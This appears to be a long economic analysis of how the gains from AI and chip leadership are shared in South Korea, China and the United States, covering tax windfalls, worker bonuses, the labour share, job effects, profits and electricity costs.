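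Samsung's workers were among the first to demand a share of the gains. In April 2026, union members rallied near its Pyeongtaek plant for a better bonus system. Jung (2026), in *Should chip tax bonanza be shared with workers, society?*, reports that after long negotiations and a strike threat, Samsung agreed to a scheme expected to pay workers in its memory division up to 600 million won each for the year. A Samsung spokesman told the New York Times that chip workers could receive as much as $430,000 if profits reached about $200 billion. A worker earning South Korea's average wage of about $2,800 a month would need almost 13 years to earn that much.

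Like American car workers in the 1940s, these workers could shut down a very profitable company, but they were a much smaller share of the country's workforce. TSMC faced no comparable dispute. When someone raised the idea of a similar scheme at a shareholder meeting, chairman C.C. Wei replied that the company had already increased bonuses over the past three years.

The government stands to collect much more than the workers. It expects Samsung and SK Hynix to pay about 125 trillion won in corporate tax in 2027, at least 100 trillion more than in 2025. To match that increase, Samsung would have to pay the maximum bonus to about 167,000 people, far more than work in its memory division. The government will also collect income tax on the bonuses.

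Divided equally, however, an extra 100 trillion won in tax revenue would come to about 1.9 million won for each of South Korea's 52 million people. That is a modest but useful sum, less than half the average monthly wage. A memory worker's maximum bonus is more than 300 times as large, and the bonuses are life-changing for the few people who receive them.

South Korea is good evidence for two premises of the case for leading. Much of the income has stayed in the country, and the government can tax it without a new tax. The expected corporate tax is about a fifth of the two companies' projected profit. Politicians had not yet decided whether to share the money.

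### The "citizen dividend" and the fall in share prices

Kim Yong-beom, the South Korean president's policy chief, proposed in a Facebook post in May 2026 that the country pay its citizens a "dividend" from taxes on AI profits. He argued that the gains of the AI era were "not the achievement of any single company".

Investors reacted on 12 May by driving the Kospi, South Korea's main share index, down by as much as 5.1 percent. It recovered part of the loss after Kim explained that he meant surplus tax revenue from the boom, not a new levy on companies, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Korea Roils Market by Floating ‘Citizen Dividend’ From AI* (2026).

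The partial recovery suggests that investors were much less worried about a dividend paid from existing taxes than about one that would take a larger share of profits. This episode therefore does not prove that sharing the gains harms a country's lead.

But a fall in share prices doesn't mean that a country will make fewer or worse chips. Suppose investors value a company at 1,000 won because it earns 100 won of profit a year, and the government announces a permanent levy of 10 won a year. The company is now worth about 900 won, even if it builds the same factories, because the levy has moved about 100 won of value from shareholders to the public. The levy would weaken the country's lead only if it made the company invest less, perhaps because selling new shares raised less money or because managers expected further levies. A single day's trading can't show whether a levy would reduce investment,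 and the Kospi was already volatile because so many people were buying chip shares.

Later investment plans offer slightly better evidence. By July, Samsung and SK Hynix had joined public agencies in planning projects worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so the dividend debate had not visibly deterred them. But by then they knew that Kim did not want a new levy, so it is still unknown how they would respond to one.

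The fall may affect politics more than investment. Stockbrokers reported in May that older South Koreans were cashing in life insurance and retirement savings to buy chip shares. People who have put their pensions into Samsung may oppose a levy on its profits even if they would receive the dividend.

### Suppliers and workers outside the bonus deal

The boom has done much less for most other South Koreans. Weak demand and Chinese competition have hurt exports of petrochemicals, steel, batteries and car parts. Sang-ha Yoon, an economist at the Korea Institute for International Economic Policy, a government-funded think tank, told the New York Times that South Korea was doing well "in a very narrow way". For workers outside AI, he said, the boom could mean "higher costs and stagnant real wages". This is his judgement rather than a wage statistic, but it closely matches Taiwan's experience.

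Subcontractors have a stronger claim than most, since their workers make parts and provide services that the chipmakers depend on. On 27 May the labour minister, Kim Young-hoon, called semiconductors a "public good" and proposed talks on "social solidarity wages", which would share the chipmakers' gains more widely. The main opposition party objected to the government interfering in a private company's profits. The industry minister wanted the chipmakers to reinvest the profits, according to *Korea weighs how to use Samsung, SK hynix-driven tax windfall* (Jo, 2026).

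Kim took the idea from the Nordic countries, but Samsung's settlement is nearly the reverse of Sweden's policy of equal pay across companies. Samsung's workers bargained for as much of their own company's profit as they could get. A supplier that loses its best technicians to Samsung may have to raise wages, but it may not be able to afford to without a share of Samsung's profit.

The head of the Korean Confederation of Trade Unions wanted collective bargaining over the profits to include subcontracted workers. The Korea Enterprises Federation told its members not to bargain over how they distribute profits. Kim Gi-seung, an economist at Pusan National University, said existing law doesn't let a third party decide what each company's workers should receive. An earlier attempt to help suppliers had also achieved little. In 2011 former prime minister Chung Un-chan proposed that large companies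 share profits above their annual targets with suppliers, but after strong opposition the government settled for voluntary agreements supported by incentives.

Ahn Jong-ki, a labour researcher at Korea University, suggests giving companies that raise subcontractors' pay an advantage in public contracts, regulation and tax. This would be easier to pass than a compulsory scheme. But Samsung and SK Hynix, with hundreds of trillions of won in profit, may have little need for these advantages.

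### The Future Response Fund

The South Korean government decided to put much of the tax windfall into a fund. On 5 July 2026 the president's chief of staff, Kang Hoon-sik, announced a "Future Response Fund" and said the country should not "squander" the money. Connor (2026) reported in *South Korea plans future fund fueled by chip boom* that the fund would help pay for three "mega projects" in semiconductors, AI data centres and physical AI, which includes robots. It would also help people in their twenties and thirties with housing, jobs and starting companies, partly in response to K-shaped inequality.

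In September the government proposed a fund of 162.3 trillion won, nearly all of it "windfall revenue", meaning tax receipts above their long-term trend. The budget ministry distinguishes this from "excess revenue", the amount by which receipts exceed the official forecast. For example, if the trend were 400 trillion won, the forecast 550 trillion and actual receipts 590 trillion, the forecast would include 150 trillion of windfall revenue, and excess revenue would be 40 trillion. The distinction matters because existing law sends excess revenue first to local government and education, then to debt repayment.

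The opposition People Power Party wanted to use the money to reduce government debt instead. The two main parties reached a deal on 2 December, described in The Korea Times' *National Assembly passes record 825 trillion won budget for 2027* (2026). The government got its fund but can change only 20 percent of the fund's spending, instead of 30 percent, without parliament's approval. It may also use any surplus in the fund to pay off government bonds. The National Assembly passed the law by 158 votes to 95, with 9 abstentions, according to Edaily's *[속보]미래대응기금 설치법, 본회의 통과…찬성 158인* (2026).

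The fund should start in 2027 with about 201.5 trillion won, including 39.2 trillion of excess revenue (The Korea Herald, *Future Fund expected to set sail with more than W200tr*, 2026). The total is roughly a month's average pay for every resident, but residents will not receive it as a payment because parliament has not enacted Kim Yong-beom's citizen dividend.

South Korea has therefore captured a large share of the gains from its lead but has not yet shared most of them. Most of the money for the mega projects goes back into the industries that produced the windfall. This may strengthen the country's lead, but it will raise typical incomes only if the projects create good jobs outside the chip companies or produce more revenue to share later. Housing and job support would help people sooner, but mainly younger people. A subcontractor's employee in his fifties may get nothing from either.

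Government spending outside the fund is rising too. Korea Pro's *South Korea’s 2027 budget aims to spread chip gains* (2026) reports that the 2027 budget is 13.3 percent larger than the original 2026 budget. It includes 2.9 trillion won for creating jobs, consumer finance and stable housing, according to Oh's *2027 budget of KRW 825T approved, targets help in everyday living* (2026), published on the government's website. That amount is small compared with the fund and with a tax windfall of 100 trillion won.

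Saving part of the windfall makes sense because memory profits rise and fall sharply. If the two companies' profits fell back to their 2025 level, most of the extra tax revenue would disappear, and a government that had spent it on permanent benefits would have to cut them, borrow or raise other taxes. The fund could keep paying for housing and jobs through a downturn if the mega projects had not already used up the money.

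## China, 2020 to 2026: curbing technology firms, then promoting them

South Korea's government took its share of the chip boom through ordinary taxes, but China restrained its most successful technology companies with fines, bans and new rules, partly in the name of sharing wealth. China later eased these measures, and in 2025 it adopted a national plan to spread AI through the economy.

Before the crackdown, China was among the world's leaders in using digital technology, especially for payments and shopping. In 2021 its five largest internet firms had a combined market value of $1.87 trillion, or about 10.5 percent of China's GDP, according to City University of Hong Kong.

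### From Ant's halted listing to the easing

In late October 2020, Ant Group, a payments and lending company affiliated with the online retailer Alibaba, was about to hold the largest share sale in history when its co-founder Jack Ma criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. Regulators summoned him to a meeting soon afterwards, and on 3 November the Shanghai Stock Exchange halted the sale. Its *Decision to Suspend the Listing of Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2020) cites the meeting and a change in financial technology regulation.

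New antitrust guidelines for internet platforms took effect in February 2021. In April regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) for forcing merchants to sell only on its site, and in October they fined the food delivery company Meituan 3.4 billion yuan. Between the two fines, the government banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects, and President Xi Jinping began a campaign for "common prosperity".

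The government eased its curbs gradually. Regulators ended their overhaul of Ant in 2023 with a fine of about 7 billion yuan. By late 2024 officials were enforcing the tutoring ban less strictly, as the Taipei Times (2024) reported, and in February 2025 Xi met Ma and other technology executives in Beijing. The government still intervenes when it wants to. In 2026 it blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents.

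### Several motives at once

Financial risk is a good explanation for the action against Ant. *Weekly Review 46/2020* (2020), from the Bank of Finland research institute BOFIT, describes draft rules that would have made online lenders fund much more of each loan themselves. Suppose Ant arranged a 100-yuan loan and partner banks supplied 98 yuan. If the borrower defaulted, the banks would bear nearly all the loss, so Ant had little reason to choose borrowers carefully.

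Chinese regulators investigated the ride-hailing company DiDi days after it sold shares in New York in 2021, officially because of data security. Party control and distribution are harder to separate as motives, because Xi combined them. In *Making Solid Progress Toward Common Prosperity* (2022), the published version of an August 2021 speech, Xi called for limits on "excessively high income" and better public services for the poor. He also opposed the "disorderly expansion of capital" and said that common prosperity would strengthen the Party's long-term rule.

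The order of events suggests that distribution was not the main reason for the first measures. Pei (2021) notes that Xi put common prosperity on the Party's agenda at the end of October 2020, days before the exchange halted Ant's listing. But the public campaign for it started in August 2021, four months after Alibaba's fine.

### What the companies gave

Alibaba pledged 100 billion yuan ($15.5 billion) over five years, and Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, set aside about $15 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Pledges $15.5 Billion to ‘Common Prosperity’ Drive* (2021). Together, the two pledges equaled about $22 for each of China's 1.4 billion people.

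Little of this money was for direct payments to households. Alibaba pledged money for purposes such as digital infrastructure in poorer regions, lower costs for small businesses and better benefits for gig workers, according to Caixin's *Alibaba Jumps on ‘Common Prosperity’ Bandwagon With $15.5 Billion Pledge* (2021). Alibaba might have made some of these investments anyway. Meituan's founder, Wang Xing, gave $2.3 billion in shares to his own foundation while regulators were investigating his company (Harvard Kennedy School, 2025). Some scholars called such gifts "protection money" that did not buy protection, according to The Asia Business Daily's *China's 6 Major Big Tech Companies Donate 30 Trillion Won to Authorities*.

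Taxes would have been a more dependable source of money. Xi's speech proposed trials of a property tax, but the government put off expanding them in 2022 as the housing market slumped. He also warned against the "idleness-breeding trap of welfarism", so he probably never intended to offer large cash benefits.

### Share prices and venture capital

Alibaba's American-listed shares lost more than $400 billion in value between October 2020 and September 2021, according to The Jakarta Post (2021). Its fine and pledge together came to about $18 billion. Most of what Alibaba's shareholders lost therefore never reached the public, as the proceeds of a levy would have. Some may have gone to rival sites and to merchants who could now use them.

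Not all of the fall was due to regulation. Economists try to isolate the effect of news with event studies, which compare a share's return around an announcement with the return predicted from the wider market's movements. One such study, described by Oxford Law Blogs (2025), attributes a fall of roughly 9 to 18 percent to the case over Alibaba's exclusive selling rule. Chou and Wang, in *The antitrust crackdown on big tech*, found that China's crackdown substantially reduced share returns, while American and European enforcement had no significant effect.

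Some investors expected start-ups to benefit. One told Bloomberg Businessweek (*China Comes For Its Tech Giants*, 2021) that venture capitalists had been dropping deals because a technology giant might enter the same market.

Rong, Sokol and colleagues (2023) tested this hope in *Antitrust Platform Tech Regulation and Competition*. They compared 127 industries with 41 others in which Alibaba, Tencent and four other platforms were heavily involved, over the year before and the year after the guidelines took effect. They left out the platforms' own investments. Their later summary, *When Platform Antitrust Chills Entrepreneurship*, reports that monthly investments in the 41 industries fell 23 percent relative to the others, and the number of new firms fell 17 percent.

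| Monthly average per industry | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investments, exposed industries | 3.43 | 3.08 | −10% |
| Investments, other industries | 3.84 | 5.18 | +35% |
| New firms, exposed industries | 5.91 | 2.90 | −51% |
| New firms, other industries | 5.84 | 3.93 | −33% |

Investment in the exposed industries fell only slightly, by an amount small enough to be chance. Most of the gap opened because investment elsewhere grew. Across all 168 industries, the number of investments rose by about a quarter. This looks more like capital moving to other industries, or the exposed industries missing out on a boom, than a collapse. The fall in new firms is more worrying, although databases often record young companies late, which would exaggerate the fall in both the exposed industries and the rest.

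The study also can't isolate the effect of antitrust policy, because the exposed industries include school tutoring and ride-hailing, which the government targeted with other measures in the same year. The pandemic also made the base year unusual by pushing people online, though investment in the two groups followed similar trends before the guidelines. The main analysis leaves out industries favoured by "Made in China 2025", a plan to promote advanced manufacturing and information technology, so money that moved from shopping apps to chips would probably not appear in it.

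Antitrust enforcement does not always deter investors. *The Effect of Antitrust Enforcement on Venture Capital Investments* (2023) found that venture investment fell in parts of the United States that lost protection when the government closed antitrust field offices in 2013. In China, Rong and colleagues blame uncertainty about which business models the government would allow next. That seems plausible, since the government had just abolished an industry.

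Fortune (2024) repeated a much more dramatic claim, that the number of companies founded in China had dropped from 51,302 in 2018 to 1,202 in 2023. Xu (2024) reported in *Insiders Deny Report of 98% Dive in Chinese Startups Last Year* that the founder of the firm that supplied the data rejected this use of it because her database covers only selected companies. According to another data firm, the number of companies that received private equity investment fell 36 percent over the same period.

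Xu also reports that advanced manufacturing and new energy accounted for 35 percent of fundraising deals in 2023, three times their share in 2018. If the same shares apply to all companies that received investment, the number of funded companies in those two sectors nearly doubled, while the number in all other sectors fell by about half. But some of the decline came before the crackdown. Investors cut funding for Chinese AI companies significantly in 2019, according to *Innovation ecosystems theory revisited* (2025).

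### Jobs and the tutoring ban

The tutoring ban had the clearest effect on jobs. *The Economic Toll of China's Tutoring Ban* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares cities with many school-age children, where tutoring had been a bigger business, with cities that had fewer. It estimates that the ban eliminated more than three million job openings in four months and cost the government at least 11 billion yuan in value-added tax over 18 months. The first figure counts openings rather than jobs, and the national totals are rough extrapolations, but hiring was still depressed at the end of 2022.

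The government had hoped to help poorer families compete. *Unintended Consequences of China's Double Reduction Policy* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) uses a household survey and compares cities by how strictly they enforced the policy. On average, families spent more on tutoring because they replaced large classes with private tutors. The poorest quarter of families could not afford private tutors, and their children's results got worse.

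The number of jobs lost to the rest of the crackdown is much harder to estimate. Alibaba, Tencent and the phone maker Xiaomi dismissed thousands of people in 2022, according to The Star's *Xi’s tech crackdown fuels another crisis* (2022). But Shanghai was locked down for about two months that spring, and property developers were defaulting on their debts. Global Business Journalism also lists the trade war with the United States and foreign bans on Chinese apps among the causes of technology layoffs. A company that sells advertising to shops and property developers would have cut staff in 2022 even without regulatory action against it.

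### Whether workers gained

Delivery workers were the most likely to gain, because platforms set their pay and deadlines. In July 2021 the government told food delivery companies to make sure riders earned at least the local minimum wage and not to set the tightest possible deadlines. In 2022 it began a trial of injury insurance for platform workers.

Competition later led companies to make some of their more valuable promises to delivery riders. When the online retailer JD.com entered food delivery in 2025, it offered full-time riders social insurance, and Meituan announced plans to contribute to its own riders' insurance. Antitrust action may have helped by making it harder for Meituan to tie restaurants to its service, but no study has shown this. In 2026, the government was still asking for fair wages and better social security for China's 200 million gig workers, according to a news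 item published alongside the summary by Rong and colleagues. This request suggests that the earlier rules had not solved the problem.

Median disposable income per person rose throughout, from 27,540 yuan in 2020 to 34,707 yuan in 2024, according to China's National Bureau of Statistics. That is an increase of about 22 percent after inflation, though growth looks faster because the pandemic had held down the 2020 figure. Average income rose slightly more, so the median fell from 85.6 to 84.0 percent of the average. There is no sign that the campaign narrowed this gap, although the gap might have widened further without it.

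China's digital leadership did not visibly raise its national income either. Its economy has grown faster than the US economy for decades, largely because it started far behind and could copy more advanced economies, and its growth slowed while its internet companies were at their largest.

### AI Plus and the 2026 job measures

In August 2025 China's State Council, the national cabinet, published its "AI Plus" plan in *Opinions of the State Council* (2025). The plan covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. It aims for more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and new smart devices by 2027, and more than 90 percent by 2030. It also supports better models, chips and open-source software, but it mainly emphasizes use, in line with Ding's theory of diffusion.

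Progress in AI adoption is hard to judge. Xinhua's *China to launch initiative to boost employment amid AI advances* (2026) put the adoption rate in "key industries" above 80 percent. Two weeks later, Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026) reported that just over 30 percent of manufacturers with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan had adopted AI by the end of 2025. The lower figure is more useful because it covers a defined group of firms, although a factory could count as an adopter even if it used little AI.

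The State Council wants AI to enable "all people to share in the benefits", but for workers the plan mainly offers training and support for industries that could create jobs. Guidelines from October 2026 go further by directing officials to introduce AI first in dangerous work and hard-to-fill jobs, and to control how fast it spreads in labour-intensive industries, according to Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026). The government also encourages companies to warn employees before introducing AI on a large scale.

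These measures could give workers time to adjust, which Britain's handloom weavers never had. But they also conflict with the adoption targets, because a local official can't easily push factories to adopt AI quickly while holding them back to protect jobs. The guidelines promise to adapt the distribution of income to AI, but Xinhua's report mentions no new tax or payment.

### Whether the curbs cost China its position

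Chinese laboratories are close behind the American leaders in AI models, but China has only about a seventh of America's AI computing power.

The curbs could have slowed Chinese AI. They reduced the value of the companies with the most data, engineers and cash, and discouraged investors from backing young firms. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, closed its investment department in January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT appeared. Without the curbs, a Chinese company might have produced a rival to ChatGPT sooner.

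However, the United States already led in large language models before the crackdown. OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in mid-2020, months before regulators stopped Ant's listing. Since October 2022, American export controls have also limited China's access to the best AI chips, and these controls explain its shortage of computing power better than Alibaba's antitrust fine does. The companies recovered enough to invest heavily. In February 2025, Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud computing and AI over three years, about 20 times its fine.

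The crackdown may have pushed money and engineers out of shopping apps and tutoring and into chips and AI. The investment figures fit this more favourable reading, but they don't show that the crackdown caused the shift, because state subsidies and the export controls encouraged it too. There is also little evidence on whether engineers dismissed by internet companies went on to build AI models. A study of 280 Chinese cities, described by ECGI, a corporate governance research network, found that government venture funds increased early-stage investment but seemed to discourage people from starting companies in industries the government did not favour.

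The curbs probably kept some new companies from forming in China and slowed its progress, but didn't end its position as the main challenger in AI. They are poor evidence on whether sharing the gains weakens a country's lead, because China shared so little of the gains. The case also gives little support to Americans who warn that public ownership of AI companies would hand China the lead. Investors in Chinese technology had to fear sudden bans and rules that might change again, and a government can take a fixed share of profits without creating either risk.

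## The United States since 2022: who has gained from the AI lead so far

The United States has done little to restrain its AI companies or impose special taxes on them, so its experience shows how widely the gains from leading in AI are shared when a government leaves their distribution mostly to the market. American companies lead in AI models and own most of the world's AI computing power. Households could gain from that through pay, shares, cheap services and tax revenue, and lose through job cuts, higher electricity bills and investment that goes elsewhere. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so there are less than four years of data on these effects.

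### Output and pay

The American economy grew at an annualised rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, as Brown (2026) reported in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*. The government raised the figure from its first estimate of 3.4 percent, partly because companies had invested more in AI data centres and software. A single quarter is a poor guide, though, since the rate was close to zero in two quarters of 2025.

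Growth over a full year looks more ordinary. Business output rose 2.3 percent and output per hour rose 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Both figures predate the upward revision to growth, so they will probably rise a little.

AI investment also adds less to GDP than the amount spent, partly because some of the equipment is imported. When a company buys an imported server, statisticians add the price to investment and subtract the same amount as an import, which leaves GDP unchanged. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* that net imports of the large computers used for AI reached an annual rate of $450 billion in the summer of 2026, up from roughly $50 billion a year through 2023.

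Output per hour has grown 2.2 percent a year since the end of 2019, faster than the 1.5 percent of the previous twelve years but the same as the average since 1947. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Roytburg that most of the recent gains came from a decade of ordinary automation, tighter hiring and capital spending, not from AI.

Average pay has grown more slowly than output per hour in every year since ChatGPT appeared.

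| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in output per hour | 2.0% | 3.2% | 2.3% | 2.1% (on the year) |
| Growth in real hourly pay and benefits | 0.1% | 2.2% | 1.4% | 1.0% (on the year) |
| Employees' share of national income | 51.5% | 51.4% | 50.9% | 49.6% |

Between 2022 and 2025, output per hour rose by a total of 7.7 percent and real hourly pay and benefits by 3.7 percent. The pay figure is an average, so a typical worker may have gained less. Weak pay growth in 2026 also has an obvious cause outside AI. War drove up oil prices, and real hourly pay fell at an annual rate of 1.9 percent in the second quarter.

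### The record-low labour share

The 49.6 percent in the table is employees' pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income (GDI), the total income earned from producing a country's output. Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026) calls the fall below half the first since 1929. Its title refers to GDP, which should equal GDI in principle, but the government measures the two separately.

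The annual tables support the claim about 1929. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic income* puts employees' pay at 53.0 percent for 2021 and 50.9 percent for 2025, so 2026 could well be the first full year below half in almost a century. An older edition of the same table gives 49.5 percent for 1929. But many more Americans worked for themselves then, on farms and in shops, and the measure leaves out their earnings. The low share in 1929 therefore doesn't mean that owners of capital were taking as much as they do now.

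The Bureau of Labor Statistics measures the labour share of businesses outside farming, including an estimate of what the self-employed earn from their work. That share was 53.0 percent in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. It peaked at 66.2 percent in 1960, according to *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026).

Generative AI can't have caused most of this decline. The business labour share stayed around 63 percent for much of the late twentieth century, then fell steadily after 2000 as superstar firms grew and companies automated. *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026), by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, puts the further drop since the pandemic at 1.6 percentage points, so most of the fall from 63 percent had happened before 2020.

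The timing of the latest fall further limits how much of it AI could explain. Employees' share of GDI fell 3.4 percentage points between 2021 and the third quarter of 2026. It fell 1.3 points in 2022, nearly all of it before ChatGPT existed, and 0.8 points over the next three years. It has fallen another 1.3 points since 2025, while higher oil prices were eroding real pay and probably raising energy companies' profits. Unless something else was pushing the share up, AI could explain at most 2.1 of the 3.4 points, and probably much less.

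Without AI, the labour share might have risen. In the business cycles before 2000, it usually recovered late in an expansion, when employers had to compete for staff. It hasn't recovered this time, and AI could be one reason, but it didn't recover much in the two expansions after 2000 either.

The New York Fed economists also asked whether output had moved to industries that pay out less of their income in wages. They divided the economy into fourteen sectors and found that the whole fall in the payroll share between 2019 and 2024 happened within sectors, as it had in the early 2000s and after 2007. So the technology sector's growth did not by itself lower the national share. The economists' data end before the largest AI investments, and they did not test for AI's effect. The share would also fall within sectors if AI were replacing workers across the economy, or if customers were moving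 to superstar firms in the same industry.

Part of the longer decline in the labour share reflects tax planning. Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick attribute about a third of the fall in the corporate labour share since 2000 to business owners relabelling their pay as profit. A doctor who owns a clinic and takes $300,000 as profit instead of salary lowers the labour share, even though the doctor's income is unchanged. Jared Bernstein, a former economic adviser to President Biden, cites this work in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?* but still considers the remaining decline a serious problem. He quotes an estimate that real hourly wages have risen 3 percent since the end of 2019, while profits have risen 50 percent.

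AI investment can also lower labour's share of gross domestic income (GDI) without making shareholders richer, because GDI includes the cost of replacing worn-out equipment. If companies buy $500 billion of servers that last five years, replacing them costs $100 billion a year. That is about 0.3 percent of American GDI, and it goes to neither wages nor profit.

AI has probably deepened the fall a little, mainly by raising profits and depreciation in a few large industries. But the evidence for this is mostly timing, and the oil shock has made even that harder to interpret.

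### Young workers in exposed occupations

Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, economists at Stanford, have produced the best-known evidence that Americans are losing jobs to AI. They used monthly records for millions of workers from ADP, a payroll company, and ranked occupations by how much of the work AI can do. Between late 2022 and July 2025, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell 6 percent in the most exposed occupations, which include software development and customer service. Employment of older workers in the same occupations rose by 6 to 9 percent.

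Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations within the same firm, because a company with falling sales may stop hiring young people for reasons unrelated to AI. They found that employment of young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 13 percent relative to young workers in the least exposed, while pay changed little. The job losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate work, and hardly appeared where people use it to help them do the work.

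The results Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported might also reflect technology companies' over-hiring during the pandemic or the steep rise in interest rates in 2022. They found similar results when they left out technology firms, which helps to rule out over-hiring. Leaving those firms out does less to rule out interest rates, since higher borrowing costs could lead any employer to put off hiring junior office staff.

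Other researchers found no sign of disruption. Economists at Yale's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution compared how quickly the mix of occupations changed after ChatGPT's release with how quickly it changed after personal computers and the internet arrived. By mid-2025 the mix was changing only slightly faster than in the internet's early years, and the change had begun before ChatGPT. The think tank EIG found that between 2022 and early 2025 unemployment rose less among the workers most exposed to AI than among those least exposed.

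Both sets of findings can be true. If workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations make up 2 percent of the workforce, a 13 percent fall in their employment removes about one job in 400. That loss would be hard to detect in a survey of the whole workforce, but it matters a great deal to a graduate looking for a first job. The Danish evidence shows a similar pattern, with employment falling among young workers in exposed occupations but no effect on the average AI user's pay.

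These results come from a period when AI agents could do little work alone, so they may understate AI's current effects. More recently, total hours worked in nonfarm businesses rose only 0.2 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That could reflect AI, but high interest rates and lower immigration would also slow growth in hours.

Americans' expectations about AI and jobs are more pessimistic than the studies' findings. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), from CNAS, a Washington national security think tank, cites a poll in which 70 percent of respondents expected AI to reduce job opportunities and 7 percent expected it to increase them.

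### Who owns the profits

Chipmakers have gained most clearly. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips. Its annual profit rose from $4.4 billion in the financial year ending in January 2023 to $72.9 billion two years later, and has kept growing. Microsoft and Alphabet, which rent out computing power, each make more than $100 billion a year in profit, though much of that still comes from older businesses such as office software and advertising.

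Model developers have done less well. OpenAI reportedly lost about $5 billion in 2024 on revenue of $3.7 billion, and its losses have grown since. CNAS considers it unsettled whether developers will find a reliable way to make money, particularly if cheap models prove good enough for most customers.

The chipmakers' profits are connected to the developers' losses. Suppose investors put $10 billion into a laboratory, which spends it all on chips, and the chipmaker keeps $6 billion of that as profit. The chipmaker's shareholders gain, but their gain comes from the laboratory's investors rather than from AI users. CNAS also warns of "circular financing", in which a supplier invests in its own customer. Some of the profit reported so far could therefore turn out to be a transfer from one group of investors to another.

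Profits across the whole economy rose by $400.9 billion at an annual rate in the second quarter of 2026, after rising by $74.4 billion in the first, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis. Those figures cover every industry, including oil, so they don't show how much of the increase came from AI.

In 2025, the richest 1 percent of American households held about half of all household-owned shares and mutual funds, according to Federal Reserve figures. The next 9 percent held 37 percent, and the bottom half held about 1 percent. If AI companies' shares gained $1 trillion and households owned them in the same proportions, the average gain would be about $380,000 for a household in the top 1 percent, $2,300 for one between the median and the top tenth, and $150 for one in the bottom half.

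This leaves out traditional pension funds, which spread some of the gain more widely. Foreign investors hold nearly a fifth of American shares, so part of the profit leaves the country.

### What users gain

A free chatbot adds almost nothing to GDP, however useful it is. To estimate the value of generative AI to users, Brynjolfsson and Avinash Collis asked Americans how much money they would need to give it up for a month. The average was $98. For about 82 million adult users over the whole of 2024, that came to $97 billion, or more than $700 per household. The companies supplying it earned about $7 billion from American users that year.

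On these figures, suppliers collected about 7 percent of the total value as revenue and made no profit on it. This is close to Nordhaus's finding that innovators keep little of what their innovations are worth. The estimate is rough because people struggle to price something they are used to getting free. Users are better educated than the average American, so the benefit is uneven, though much less uneven than share ownership.

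AI prices have continued to fall. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given score on a test of AI models was falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that cost $10 one year would cost less than 80 cents the next. Customers often switch to a better model instead of paying less for the same one, so their bills may not shrink.

Very little of this benefit depends on the United States being ahead, since a student in Madrid can use the same free chatbot as a student in Ohio.

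Households would gain most from firms using AI to cut the cost of ordinary goods and services, but AI has spread fastest in industries that take up little of a typical family's budget. In August 2025, 9.7 percent of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services, up from 3.7 percent two years earlier. The share was about 25 percent in the information industry, which includes software and publishing, and 2.5 percent in hotels and restaurants. Later surveys show much higher overall use, partly because the Bureau widened the question to cover any business function.

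### Federal, state and local budgets

AI's net effect on federal revenue is unknown because federal accounts don't separate AI from other sources of income. Highly paid engineers owe income tax on their salaries and shares, and investors owe capital gains tax when they sell. But the 2025 deduction for data centre equipment defers much of AI companies' corporate tax.

California offers the clearest evidence of a gain, because it taxes the incomes of many AI workers and investors. In November 2025 the state's Legislative Analyst's Office attributed much of an unexpected rise in income tax revenue to enthusiasm for AI. It also warned that share prices looked too high. The Office expected existing spending rules to absorb almost all the extra money and still forecast a deficit of nearly $18 billion.

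Other states have given up revenue to attract data centres. Virginia's sales tax exemption cost $928 million in the 2023 financial year, according to the state legislature's audit commission. In less than two years, Texas raised its forecast of what a similar exemption would cost in 2025 from $130 million to $1 billion. Local governments do better because they tax the buildings and equipment. In the five Virginia localities with the most established data centre markets, these taxes supplied from less than 1 percent to 31 percent of local revenue. A county with many data centres can therefore pay its teachers more, while the rest of the state shares the cost of the exemption.

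### Electricity bills and other investment

Data centres can lower or raise a household's electricity price, depending on whether the grid has spare capacity. Suppose a grid costs $1 billion a year to run and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so each kilowatt-hour costs 10 cents. If data centres buy another 2 billion without requiring new plants or lines, the price falls to 8.3 cents, ignoring the cost of extra fuel. If the grid has to spend an extra $400 million a year to serve them, the price rises to 11.7 cents for everyone.

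Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that between 2019 and 2024, electricity prices tended to rise less in states where demand grew more. Spending on power lines and on dealing with storms and wildfires raised prices more than data centres did.

PJM, a grid operator that serves about 67 million people from New Jersey to Illinois, holds auctions in which it pays power plants to be available when demand is highest. The price rose from $29 per megawatt-day for the year beginning in June 2024 to $270 for the next year and $333 for the year beginning in June 2027. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $23.1 billion of the cost over three auctions to existing and expected data centres. That is about $115 a year for each resident, although businesses pay part of it directly.

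Virginia's audit commission found that data centres were paying their share of current costs, but estimated that growth in data centres could add $14 to $37 a month, before inflation, to a typical household's electricity bill by 2040. A state can reduce that increase by making data centres pay for the power plants and lines built to serve them, which would cost AI companies little compared with what they spend on chips.

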